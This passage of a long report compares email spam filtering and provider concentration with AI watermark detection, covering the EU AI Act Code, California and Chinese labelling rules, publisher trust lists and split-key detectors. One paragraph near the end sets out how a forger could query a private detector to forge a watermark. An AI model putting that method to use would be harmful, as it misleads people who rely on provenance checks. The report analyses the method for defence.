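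Small senders have difficulty getting such a decision changed. Neither Google nor Yahoo keeps an allowlist that a sender can apply to join. Yahoo invites senders with delivery problems to fill in a form, and may adjust their reputation after a review. According to Google's FAQ, only bulk senders who meet all its requirements are eligible for "mitigation", its term for help with delivery problems. Read literally, this excludes a dentist who sends 40 appointment reminders a day from a correctly configured server. The dentist may not see what is wrong, because Google's Postmaster Tools dashboards can leave out data on days when a sender's volume is low.

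### How concentrated email has become

Researchers usually measure concentration by collecting the MX records for a list of domains and counting how many of those domains each company receives mail for.

| Count | Domains that accept mail | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 93,538 domains that stayed popular for four years | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
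| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 580,537 randomly chosen .com domains | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | About 659,000 of the million most popular domains | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

The first two rows come from *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021). Google and Microsoft together received mail for 39.3% of the popular domains on that paper's list in 2021 and for 38.6% of those on Berezin's list in 2026. The two studies used different lists and methods, so these figures don't show whether concentration has stopped growing.

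Berezin identifies the provider mainly from the server name in the MX record, which can be misleading. The domain gsipartners.com listed a mail server under its own name, but the server was Google's. Liu and colleagues caught such cases by also checking how the server identified itself when they connected. When they tested the simpler method on 200 .com domains with unusual MX records, it identified the right provider only 40% of the time. Berezin acknowledges that some outside services look like a domain's own server in his data, so the true share of popular domains that run their own servers is probably below 22.4%.

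The trend within each study is more reliable. Among the popular domains that Liu and colleagues followed, Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% between 2017 and 2021 and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%, while the share with their own servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. Berezin found that the share of domains with their own servers halved from 44.6% in 2016, though the older figures come from a somewhat different list of domains.

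A provider's share of domains can differ from its share of mailboxes or messages, because each domain counts once however many accounts it has. All of Gmail's personal accounts are at one or two domains, but Gmail had an estimated 1.5 billion users in 2021, according to Patringenaru (2021) in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, a university article about the study by Liu and colleagues. *The Death of Decentralized Email* says that five companies serve over 90% of email users but gives no source.

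Some domain counts are also doubtful. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) credits Google with 53.7 million domains, but Google's main mail server appears only 9.6 million times in the same data. A typical customer lists about five Google servers, so the larger number probably includes each customer several times.

The 38.6% is also a poor measure of the reach of the bulk-sender rules. It covers Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, the paid services that organisations use with their own domains, whereas Google's and Microsoft's rules protect personal accounts.

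### Did filtering drive people to the large providers?

Carlos Fenollosa ran his own mail server from 1999 until September 2022, when he moved his domain to one of the large companies. Fenollosa (2022) writes in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* that other servers rejected mail from home connections, so he rented a server in a data centre. He set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, registered with Google's and Microsoft's tools for senders, and got full marks from a site that tests mail servers. He had used the same IP address for ten years, only for personal mail. His messages still disappeared, often without an error, and he blamed blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses. He accused the large companies of using spam as an excuse to stifle competition.

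Others have had no such trouble. When programmers on Hacker News discussed Berezin's figures in August 2026, one said they had run their own server for about 35 years and that their mail usually reached even Google and Microsoft. Another, with 25 years' experience, had recently moved to a new hosting company and expected its addresses to be unusable, but everything worked. A third ended up on a blocklist every three or four years and usually got off it by following its removal procedure. A fourth had correct settings, no blocklist entries and a place on a public list of reputable senders, but still had constant problems with Outlook and Gmail.

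These are anonymous anecdotes, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post, but they show that running a mail server is still possible. They also suggest that luck matters, since two careful operators can get very different results depending on who used their IP addresses before or who uses neighboring ones. Long-established domains may have an advantage that newcomers can't buy.

The domain counts cannot settle the argument, partly because they rely on MX records, which show where a domain receives mail, whereas blocklists and poor reputations mainly hurt the mail it sends. An owner with that problem can keep the mailboxes on their own server and pay a commercial service to send the mail. One Hacker News commenter did this with Amazon's service and said it solved all their delivery problems. If rejected mail were the only reason to give up a mail server, more owners would probably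 have outsourced only the sending.

Incoming spam also creates work, because somebody has to maintain the filter. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 481 technical documents related to email that standards bodies had published by September 2021. In the study by Liu and colleagues, outside security firms received the mail of about 17.5% of the US government domains in 2021. These firms remove the spam and pass the rest to the customer's own mail service. Filtering therefore pushes organisations towards specialists, which need not be Google or Microsoft.

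Convenience also explains much of the shift to large email providers. GoDaddy, which sells domains and websites, handled mail for 29% of the randomly sampled .com domains in 2021, about twice as many as Google and Microsoft together. The owners of those small sites probably used the mail service that came with their website. Larger organisations have a similar reason to choose Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, which bundle email with documents, calendars and video calls. Free storage was a strong attraction for individuals. Gmail offered a gigabyte when it launched in 2004, 500 times as much as Hotmail's free accounts.

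Organisations also worry about security. *The Email Paradox* (Giovannini and Sulzer, 2025) reports that in 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange and compromised about 250,000 mail servers that organisations ran themselves. The paper cites the attack as a danger of depending on one supplier, but it was also a good argument for letting someone else run the server. Giovannini and Sulzer's own university, EPFL in Switzerland, moved from the open-source program qmail to its own Exchange servers, and then to servers run by Microsoft.

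Differences between countries also point to causes besides spam. In 2021, Google and Microsoft handled mail for 65% of the popular Brazilian domains, but Tencent led in China and Yandex in Russia. Spam reaches all these countries, so local regulation and competitors must help determine which companies benefit from concentration.

Filtering therefore seems to be one cause among several. It convincingly explains why a new small server struggles to get its mail accepted, but it is a weaker explanation for why a university or a bakery moved its mailboxes. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) says only that large providers' treatment of IP addresses "may contribute" to concentration. The bulk-sender rules cannot explain most of the decline, since Liu and colleagues recorded it years before the rules existed. No researcher in these studies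 asked domain owners why they moved, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Fenollosa's evidence does not fully support his charge of deliberate sabotage. *The Death of Decentralized Email* agrees with him about the outcome but attributes it to many small engineering decisions, none of them part of a plan to take over email. This explanation is more plausible but less comforting, because it means well-meant defences can concentrate control of a network without anyone intending it.

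### How AI detection compares

People who filter spam have never needed a secret key from the spammer. The publishers in Ghent could run SpamAssassin, consult a blocklist and verify DKIM signatures without asking Google, but they can't check a text for Claude's watermark unless Anthropic gives them access. An open classifier is the AI detector most like a spam filter. The owner of a secret watermark can stop everyone else from looking for it, a power no mail company has over spam.

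Large mail companies have power because they have many users. Someone who wants to reach a Gmail user has to get past Gmail's filter, even if better filters exist elsewhere. Of the lessons from email, this one applies most directly to AI content, because social networks and search engines also control access to their users. Even if every AI company published its detection keys, Meta would still decide which posts to recommend.

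Mail companies and model providers also have different incentives. A mail company mostly filters what other people wrote, and its users complain if spam gets through or a wanted message goes missing. A model provider that runs a watermark detector is checking its own product. Its customers may prefer not to be identified, as many ChatGPT users told OpenAI in 2023, and a finding that its model wrote something harmful could embarrass it. Mail filters are also easier for outsiders to test. Anyone can open a few Gmail accounts, send messages to them and see which go to junk, whereas testing Claude's text detector requires Anthropic's permission.

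Google and Microsoft can also have a conflict of interest, because they both filter mail and send it for their customers. One Hacker News commenter assumed that Gmail filters messages from other Gmail accounts less strictly, but their only evidence was the amount of spam they had received from such accounts. Google applies its sender rules to Workspace customers when they write to personal Gmail accounts.

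DKIM and Content Credentials both use digital signatures, but they differ in when a signer has to earn trust. A domain owner can create a DKIM key and publish it in DNS without anyone's approval. The signature is valid from the first day, though it may count for little until the domain has built up a good record. With Content Credentials, C2PA must approve a toolmaker before checking programs will call her signature trusted. The programmer with the free photo editor would find DKIM's approach much easier to join, but she could then face Fenollosa's problem, in which every check passes and the recipient still isn't convinced.

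Both systems penalise some people for what others did. The New Zealand business lost mail because of other addresses in its range, and honest photographers lost their credentials when Nikon revoked every certificate for one camera. Fenollosa proposed several remedies for email that would also suit AI detection. Blocklists would no longer include innocent addresses near a spammer's, senders would be told when a server discarded their mail, and legitimate operators could appeal, even if they had to pay a fee. He also wanted bans to expire, starting at ten minutes and growing with each offence. A social network could apply similar bans to accounts that repeatedly post unlabelled AI content.

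A few large email receivers quickly turned DMARC from an optional standard into a condition of delivery, and many senders then did only the minimum. Platforms could likewise make Content Credentials a requirement in practice by penalising files without them. With AI content, however, the EU's marking duty came first, so legislators have had more say from the start than they had over email authentication.

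Email's history also suggests that defences spread more easily when each operator can benefit from them without waiting for others. In 1997 the cryptographer Adam Back published hashcash, a scheme in which the sender's computer has to solve a small puzzle for each recipient. This would take little computing time for one message but a great deal for a million. Hashcash needed no blocklist or judgement of senders' reputations. It failed partly because a server could not require solved puzzles until nearly everyone was sending them. Blocklists and filters spread because each administrator could install them alone and benefit the same day. A platform can adopt a classifier in the same way, but publicly detectable watermarks are more like hashcash, since a platform gains little from checking for them until most AI companies use them.

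Leaving a provider is easier in email than in AI watermarking. If the publishers in Ghent become unhappy with Google Workspace, they can edit their MX record and receive mail elsewhere at the same address, usually within a day or so. Their readers don't have to do anything. But an AI company that leaves SynthID still depends on Google's decoder to detect the watermarks in its old pictures.

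## What the law requires of those who run detectors

The EU has set binding rules for the companies that run AI detectors, whereas mail companies wrote the bulk-sender rules themselves. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output and make it detectable as AI-generated. A company that watermarks its text but offers no way to check for the watermark does not comply, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July.

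### Who has to comply, and when

A company is a provider if it puts a generative AI system on the EU market under its own name, even if the system is free or another company trained the model. Google is a provider because of the Gemini app, and so is a two-person company that sells a chatbot built on Gemini. The publishers in Ghent only use other companies' tools, so they don't have to run a detector.

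Article 50(2) covers text, images, audio and video. It exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, and systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations. The guidelines also exclude source code, captions and other very short outputs, and messages only machines will read.

According to the European Commission, the voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, adds no duties to those in the Act. In the Code, "will" marks what signatories must do, while "encouraged" and "may" mark options. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but national authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

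According to the European Commission's list, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November. They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Apple, NVIDIA, Kakao and ElevenLabs, which Google names as SynthID partners, were not among them.

| Date | What begins | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking and detection | AI systems that reach the EU market from that date |
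| 2 December 2026 | Marking and detection | AI systems already on the market |
| 2 February 2027 | Interoperable watermark detection | Signatories to the Code |

The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, gave older systems the extra four months (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That period ended this week (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The AI Act itself already requires interoperability as far as technically feasible, but the February deadline comes from the Code.

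The Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €500,000 could therefore be fined at most €15,000.

### What a signatory's detector must offer

The Code allows providers to offer detection as a specification, a program or an online service, but the European Commission prefers open standards in its guidelines. Providers must use publicly available industry standards that let any third party build a detector, ideally one that runs on the user's own device. If no such standard exists, as is the case for watermarks, a provider may use its own detector or a shared one, as long as it works with other providers' detectors.

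The guidelines call for this exception to end once a secure, private and locally run standard emerges. They give no date and don't require companies to adopt methods that are still experimental. No text watermark yet combines robustness, speed and public checking, so providers could keep control of their detectors for years without breaking the rules.

The Code's rules on free access are stricter than some providers' current terms. Every signatory must give these groups free access with no limit on the number of checks:

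- market surveillance authorities, other regulators and law enforcement
- media organisations and fact-checkers
- trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must prioritise
- independent researchers, and educational and research institutions
- civil society organisations

Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may bill some heavy users of their detectors for volume above a reasonable threshold. If an insurer and a newspaper each sent 200,000 pictures a month to a small image company's detector, the company could bill the insurer for the excess but could not bill the newspaper.

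OpenAI still decides case by case whether a newsroom may exceed its limits. The Code requires providers to give the media unlimited access, so a newsroom that OpenAI turned down would have a strong argument for getting it. Providers do have to verify that an applicant really is a newsroom, and the Code encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks, but those limits are optional. Google's free Detector also has daily limits, so Google needs to give the groups entitled to unlimited access another way to run large numbers of checks.

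The exception for text covers only free-form text, the kind people copy and paste. PDFs, Word documents and web pages can carry signed metadata, which anyone should be able to check. The Code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

The Code lets a provider restrict who can check text because text watermarks are less reliable. That reason is much stronger for a paragraph than for a 3,000-word essay, but the exception covers both. A provider could let everyone check long texts and let only experts check short ones. The accused student could then check her own essay.

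### Uploads, results and closures

The Code requires signatories to use submitted content only for detection, with narrow exceptions such as security, and to delete it immediately afterwards. They may keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. Google keeps a fingerprint of each file for 24 hours, which could fall under that exception if its purpose is to prevent abuse. The Code also encourages providers to accept data that is derived from the file but does not reveal its contents, which would suit a reporter protecting a source.

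Where technically feasible, a detection result must state whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. The student could compare the hash in the signed result with the hash of her own file to see whether the university had checked a different version. But the signed result doesn't have to include the score or the threshold, which she would need to argue that the match was weak.

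A signatory can retire a detector only if a replacement performs at least as well and recognises content marked for the old one. If a company stops running its detector without replacing it, perhaps because it has gone out of business, it must hand the detector to the market surveillance authorities. The authorities can then check old content, but the Code does not require them to run checks for the public, so a newspaper could lose access on the day the company closed.

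The handover rule applies only to detectors that a signatory developed itself, so a company that uses another firm's watermark has nothing to hand over. If Google ended a partnership with such a company, the company would still have to give the public a detector that recognised its old pictures, which it could not build without Google's decoder. That duty is meant to protect the public, but here it would strengthen Google's position in negotiations over terms.

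### Four ways to connect the detectors

By 2 February 2027, every signatory must adopt at least one of four solutions so that people don't have to try detectors one by one. Without such a solution, an editor might have to do that with the Ghent newsletter's photograph if it arrives without its Content Credential but still carries OpenAI's watermark.

A **common query interface** would let the editor's program send the same query to every provider's detector and read all the answers. Each provider would still run its own detector and decide how many queries to accept. If nothing indicated where the picture came from, the program might send it to thirty companies, all of which would see an unpublished photograph. Each additional detector would also raise the chance of at least one false positive, as in the earlier newsroom example.

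A new AI company could support the interface without a competitor's consent, because the Code requires a publicly available standard. The editor's program would still need a way to find the new company's detector. Somebody may therefore need to keep a register of detectors, and the Code encourages signatories to fill in any public registers that are created. The maker of a new checking program would have more difficulty, because the Code says detectors should serve "third-party integrators" but does not give them unlimited free checks.

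A **public signpost** is a mark in the content that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use. The editor's program would find OpenAI's signpost in the photograph and send the photograph only to OpenAI. If the program could read signposts on the editor's own computer, no other company would see the photograph.

A signpost can be very short because it doesn't have to prove anything. Ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 providers, whereas the hidden signatures described earlier needed hundreds. Someone could forge OpenAI's signpost on a genuine photograph, but OpenAI's detector would find no watermark. The forgery would waste a query without producing a false accusation, unless people began to treat the signpost itself as proof. If someone removed the signpost, the editor would again have to try every detector.

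OpenAI would still give the final answer and could still limit queries. A newcomer would need a signpost that checking programs recognised, and the Code does not name anyone to assign the numbers. Whoever assigned them could delay or refuse a newcomer, although assigning numbers on request requires much less judgement than C2PA's approval of products.

With a **shared detector**, a consortium of signatories would check the photograph for all its members' marks at once. The consortium would see every query and set the terms of use. The Code requires it to be open to any other signatory, including small companies, but members may protect confidential technical information, so they could still impose burdensome conditions. Companies that haven't signed the Code have no right to join.

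Google's SynthID Detector already covers several companies, but Google runs it and chooses its partners. To qualify as a shared detector under the Code, it would need a consortium that any signatory could join. A start-up that signed the Code could then insist on admission and would not need Google's consent.

Signatories may also use **another solution** under the Code if it makes their detectors work together about as well as the first three options would. Who sees the editor's photograph would depend on the design. The Code doesn't explicitly require this option to be open to newcomers, so a company might argue that private partnerships are enough. Market surveillance authorities would have to decide whether an arrangement that left out other signatories was comparable.

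### What the signatories have chosen

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not name an option in their public accounts of how they are complying. PPC Land reports that Google cited its SynthID partnerships as its way of meeting the February requirement. Massin's announcement says the partnerships promote interoperable watermarking tools, but it mentions neither the deadline nor any of the four solutions.

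OpenAI said in May that it aimed to support industry efforts to enable verification across platforms. Anthropic promises more technical guidance on marking and detection as it becomes available. The Commission planned to launch two task forces in September for signatories to share practices and work on the technology. With two months left, a small company that wants to build on the same solution as its suppliers does not know which solution to prepare for.

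### A game developer asks Google

In the summer of 2026, the developer of a small EU-based game asked on Google's developer forum whether Google was watermarking the game's text (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*). Gemini models write the game's scenes, and the developer pays Google to use them through its API.

The developer is the provider of the game, so Article 50(2) applies to them. Under the guidelines, they may rely on the model supplier's watermark, but they remain responsible for showing that it meets the requirements. They first had to find out whether the model's text was watermarked. Google's documentation mentioned text watermarks for the Gemini app and website, but did not make clear whether text generated for developers had them too. The developer inspected a response from Google's servers and found no provenance metadata, but the words themselves could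 still have carried a watermark.

A Google representative replied that text from the interface had no watermark and that Google did not plan to add one. After checking with colleagues, the representative corrected this and said the text did have a SynthID watermark. According to another participant, the correction came on 19 August, more than two weeks after the duty began.

Other companies then asked for something they could cite in their compliance files. One, which runs a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain, pointed out that Google's answers contradicted each other. Google then referred them to a transparency resource centre and noted that forum answers were not legal advice. Google does not publish when it began watermarking each model's text.

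The same reply confirmed that no public or self-service tool existed for checking text from the interface. Google was developing text support for its AI Content Detection API but gave no release date. The open-source SynthID-Text detector could not check this text without Google's key.

The developer could now state that Google had confirmed the watermark, but could not test it or show that anyone else could detect it. The guidelines say that a provider who depends on another company's detector must ensure that the detector complies with the Act. A small customer has little power over Google's detector, and may only be able to apply pressure by switching off its product's AI features or changing suppliers.

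Even the model behind a product can change without the product's developer doing anything. Google told the restaurant company that on 1 December, the day before the transition period for existing systems ended, it would redirect requests for one older Gemini model to a newer one. A compliance file that named the old model would then have been out of date.

### Help for small firms, and dependence

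The rules save small companies a lot of work when a supplier cooperates, because they let those companies use the supplier's watermark, documentation and test results instead of developing their own. OpenAI says in *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, that its content arrives with provenance signals that customers can pass on without further investment. Customers can also use OpenAI's interface to check for those signals. A start-up whose app generates pictures with OpenAI's model could meet much of its duty this way, as long as the app doesn't remove the signals.

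About half of the organisations that had signed the Code by the end of July were small or recently founded, though many of these signed only the section on visible labels. The European Commission says companies that sell marking and detection technology may also sign. If they do, small AI companies could have an alternative to Google's or OpenAI's tools.

The developer of a product must make its output detectable, but the Code only encourages the model's supplier to provide a detector before the model goes on sale. Anthropic's business customers, for example, have to apply for access to its text detector. The legal publisher Conventus Law, writing about the draft guidelines, noted that if a model's supplier doesn't sign the Code, companies that build on the model can also become dependent on that supplier.

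Changing suppliers does not end the dependence straight away. If the game developer signed the Code and replaced Gemini with Claude, new scenes would have Anthropic's watermark, but players could still have copies of old scenes with Google's. The Code's rule on retired detectors would require the developer to keep those old scenes detectable, so the developer would need both companies' cooperation.

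The developer could instead run an open-weight model and add SynthID-Text with their own key. They would control the detector and could give a regulator access without asking Google. They would also have to keep the key secret, test the watermark, verify expert users and, as a signatory, connect the detector to everyone else's by February. For a small team, that is probably more work than adding AI text to the game.

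The rules therefore make compliance cheapest for small firms that stay with a large supplier whose marks and detector already work. A published standard for text detection would reduce the advantage of staying with a large supplier, because firms could test any supplier's output in the same way. Until one exists, the most useful change would be to require model suppliers to tell customers which outputs they mark and to let customers check those outputs.

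### California and China

The EU makes AI companies responsible for providing a detector. California does too, and will also require large platforms to look for marks. China requires platforms to check uploads but does not require AI companies to offer a detector.

| | EU, Article 50(2) | California, AI Transparency Act | China, labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 for AI providers, 1 January 2027 for platforms | 1 September 2025 |
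| AI providers covered | Any size | More than a million monthly visitors or users | No size threshold |
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who must offer a detector | The AI provider | The AI provider | Nobody |
| Who must check uploads | Nobody | Large platforms | Platforms |

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. An amendment signed in October 2025, AB 853, delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms. The law requires a large AI provider to put a hidden record in its images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. The provider must also offer a free public tool that finds the record.

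The tool must accept both uploads and web links, and it must have an interface that other programs can use. The provider may limit access only to deal with demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its AI system. The law is stricter than the EU's Code, which lets a provider choose among several forms of detector. But it would not help the student, because its detection duty does not cover text, and it would not apply to the game developer unless the game became very popular.

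California also requires AI providers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has changed a system so that it can no longer add the hidden record. This prevents an obvious way around the law, but a small company could lose access to its model in four days over a dispute about marking.

From 1 January 2027, the duties extend to social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. They must tell users when these data reliably show that content came from AI or a camera, let users inspect the data, and avoid knowingly removing the data where technically feasible. A large social network would therefore have to show the Content Credential on the Ghent photograph if the publishers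 uploaded the original file.

The platform can check the picture for Content Credentials without asking OpenAI, because C2PA's specification for them is public. It probably does not have to look for SynthID, because Google has not published a specification for detecting it. The California law thus gives platforms a reason to support C2PA's standard without giving Google control over their checks.

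Two further duties could affect people who work outside the large AI services. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly supply generative systems that fail to add the required marks, which would make these sites gatekeepers for open-weight models. Camera and phone makers must offer signed or otherwise hidden records on devices first produced for sale in California from 2028.

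China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require AI services to add visible labels and to write a record into a file's metadata. The record includes the service's name or code and a number for the content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format, so platforms can read the record without a secret key. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks.

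When someone uploads a file, the platform has to read its metadata. If the metadata shows that AI generated the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such record but the uploader declares that AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds neither but detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it can label the content as suspected AI.

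An AI company cannot block these checks by withholding a detector, but the platform has more power over the person who posts. A platform could label a photographer's genuine picture "suspected" if its classifier wrongly flags the picture as AI-generated, even without any AI provider's mark. The measures set no maximum error rate for such detection and no procedure for appealing against the label. The measures also require app stores to ask whether a new app generates content with AI and to check its labelling materials. A new AI company in China therefore needs an app store to accept those materials, though it may not need a competitor's watermark.

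## Decentralised ways to check content

A law can make a provider open its detector to others, but the provider still runs it. Decentralised checking would share the work among organisations that don't answer to one another. It would have to spread out the ability to run a check, the choice of whose marks to trust, and the decision about what readers see. A design can spread out only one of these. A public detection key, for example, would let more people run checks without changing who makes the other two decisions.

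### Why open standards are not enough

Open standards allow many organisations to provide a function but cannot make them do so. Email has open standards, yet a few large companies handle much of it. Mark Nottingham uses email as an example in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), where he calls a function centralised when one organisation or a small group can exclusively observe, control or profit from it. The document was published as RFC 9518, in the series that includes internet standards, but it gives Nottingham's own view.

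Companies can ignore a standard or use only part of it. XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets people on different services message each other, but many of its largest operators don't allow this. Large operators also have lower costs and more data for improving their products, and they can change them without negotiating with anyone.

When one part of a system is decentralised, control also tends to concentrate in another. Cryptocurrencies spread their record keeping over many computers, yet a few participants can hold much of the money or computing power, and most may run the same software. Some tasks need a single answer that everyone uses, such as which computer a web address leads to. The signposts in the EU's Code are an example, because each AI company needs a different number.

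Nottingham therefore wants people who propose decentralisation to say exactly which features of a system they mean to decentralise.

### A second trust list, for news publishers

The main signature in a Content Credential identifies only a tool, but a publisher can add a second signature to claim responsibility for the content (Kaptur, *Content provenance grows up*, 2026). A program that checks the second signature needs a way to recognise the publisher, which the official C2PA trust list does not provide.

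IPTC keeps a list for this purpose. C2PA's specification allows such additional lists, as IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) notes. Under the policy that IPTC updated in November 2026, a publisher needs two documents, in either order:

- a credential from IPTC, which confirms who the publisher is
- a certificate from one of five approved companies, which check that the organisation is registered and that the applicant may act for it

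IPTC then adds the certificate to a public list that any checking program can download. Programs can use the list to confirm a publisher's identity, but not whether its stories are true.

The list is in use but small. IPTC names eight publishers on it, including the BBC, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Deutsche Welle, and says more are joining. It says its entry rules may be restrictive while it manages the number of early participants. When the list launched, IPTC (2024) offered a fast track to media organisations it already knew well.

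The publishers in Ghent are not among those, and two people with a mailing list may not have a registered organisation either. They couldn't use their mailing service's certificate, because IPTC rejects any certificate that signs for several organisations. Being left out could make readers trust them less. Kaptur describes a study of about 2,000 news consumers in which provenance information raised trust in pictures and their sources. The effect was largest for outlets that people trusted less to begin with.

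Anyone can start a rival list of trusted signers. Christian Paquin, a Microsoft engineer, describes the simplest version as a file that gives the list's name, an address for updates, and each signer's certificates. A Flemish association of local newspapers could publish one and include the Ghent newsletter. Paquin cites a precedent from the Covid-19 pandemic, when a public list covered more than 600 issuers of vaccination records and scripts checked the issuers' keys every day.

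In Paquin's design, the checking program, the platform or the reader chooses which list to trust. Most readers would probably keep the list that came with the program. In a forum discussion of the article *The Power of Digital Provenance in the Age of AI*, one user predicted that non-technical people would not know how to add certificate issuers or would not bother, so society would depend on a preselected group. Another doubted that a small organisation like the forum's own would get verified.

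Having several lists could also confuse people. A program might show the tool that edited the town hall photograph as trusted but the publisher as unknown. IPTC's checking tool, Origin Verify, shows which list a signer is on, which is useful to a picture editor but may mean little to someone glancing at a phone.

If the largest browser ignored IPTC's list, newspapers could still use the list to check pictures from AFP, but most of the public would never see the result. IPTC also still depends on C2PA for tools, since it had to put its own signing tool through C2PA's conformance testing before checking programs would trust it.

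### Splitting a detection key among five holders

Secret sharing divides a secret among people so that a set number of them can recover it together but a smaller group cannot. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published methods for doing this in 1979, according to *S3CDM* (Chum, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose Anthropic shared its detection key among five organisations, any three of which could run a check. To keep the numbers small, let the key be 6. Shamir's method hides it in a curve, here y = 6 + 3x + 2x², whose height is 6 where x is 0. Anthropic picks the 3 and the 2 at random and gives each holder one other point on the curve:

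| Holder | x | Share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| University association | 1 | 11 |
| Press council | 2 | 20 |
| Consumer group | 3 | 33 |
| Regulator | 4 | 50 |
| Research institute | 5 | 71 |

Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind. For the first three holders, the calculation is:

(3 × 11) − (3 × 20) + 33 = 6

Two points are consistent with any starting height, so two holders cannot work out the key. A real system would use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which the shares don't reveal the key's size.

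However, holders who recovered the key for one check could keep it. They need a way to use their shares without putting them together. Part of the solution comes from Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, who designed a check in which a single provider holds the key but never sees the text. It works as follows:

1. The university's program turns each token and the tokens just before it into a number, then disguises the number by raising it to a secret random power.
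2. The provider raises the disguised number to the power of its key and returns the result, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to in public.
3. The program removes the disguise and learns whether the watermark favours that token.
4. The program counts the favoured tokens and does the statistics itself.

The provider can refuse to answer, but the university's program would detect a false answer. Anyone who later receives the text and the record of the exchange can repeat the calculation without contacting the provider. In tests with a small open-weight model, VOW detected 99.4% of 200-token watermarked texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. VOW uses a watermark that favours words on a secret list, so Google and Anthropic would have to adapt it to SynthID-Text.

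Three holders could do the provider's part together. Call one disguised number b. The first three holders return b¹¹, b²⁰ and b³³. The university's program cubes the first answer, divides by the cube of the second and multiplies by the third:

b³³ ÷ b⁶⁰ × b³³ = b⁶

This is what a provider with the key 6 would have returned, and nobody has revealed a share.

If the press council refuses to help check the student's essay, the university can still run the check with any three of the other four holders. If three holders refuse, the remaining two cannot run it. If each holder responds to 90% of requests, independently of the others, at least three will respond about 99% of the time.

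Requiring all five would lower that to 59%. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had this problem in 2025, when its election system needed key material from all three trustees to decrypt the votes and one trustee lost theirs. The association had to discard the election and planned to require only two of three trustees for the next one (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

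A low threshold makes collusion easier. Five holders can form ten different groups of three, and any such group could secretly run as many checks as it liked. It could also combine its shares to recover the key. The same key creates the watermark, so the group could then forge Claude's mark on any text, and the other two holders might never find out.

Attackers could steal the shares too, and a consumer group probably has weaker security than Anthropic. If an attacker has a 5% chance each year of breaking into each holder, the chance of getting at least three of the five shares in a year is about 0.1%. At 20% per holder, it rises to about 6%. These figures assume that the break-ins are independent, but they would not be if all five holders used the same software.

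Anthropic would still need the whole key to watermark Claude's text, so it could check any text alone, and a thief could steal the key from it. Splitting the key would therefore remove Anthropic's veto over other people's checks but add a new way to steal the key. In other systems, servers can create the shares together so that nobody ever holds the whole key. Reclaim Protocol's *OPRF Security Enhancements* explains that the company switched to this method because a court could have forced it to hand over a key it had generated. If Anthropic did the same, Claude would need help from three outside servers for every word, which would probably be far too slow.

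Keeping texts private from the holders also helps forgers. Each answer in VOW reveals whether the watermark favours a token. A forger could have a small language model suggest two candidates for each position, and ask about the second only if the watermark did not favour the first. This takes 1.5 questions per token on average, and about three-quarters of the resulting tokens are favoured. With about 300 questions, the forger could write a 200-token text with around 150 favoured tokens, more than the roughly 130 that VOW's strict threshold requires. The holders couldn't read the questions, but they might notice someone sending hundreds of small requests in a row, since an honest check needs only one batch.

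A split-key detector for AI text appears to exist only as an idea, but the cryptography behind it is older. *TOPPSS* (Jarecki, Kiayias and colleagues, 2017) used it to protect secrets stored behind a password, and the open-source library *liboprf* implements a version. As of September 2026, no independent body audited how providers manage their watermark keys, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

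A provider could instead name several detectors that can each check alone. *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, in which honest detectors always get the same result. The student would need only one detector willing to check the text. However, the provider chooses the detectors, and the design deliberately lets them fake a text that looks watermarked to outsiders, so they cannot prove to anyone else that a text carries the mark. This protects the privacy of people who use the model, but it makes a detector's result poor evidence at a disciplinary hearing.

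A split key would not depend on browsers or social networks, because universities and courts could run the software themselves. The provider would still have to create the shares, and the EU's Code does not require anyone to split a key, though it allows a consortium to run a shared detector. Somebody would also have to pay the holders. If Anthropic paid them, they might hesitate to help its critics, and if each check cost money, the student might not be able to afford one.

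### Labels from services that users choose

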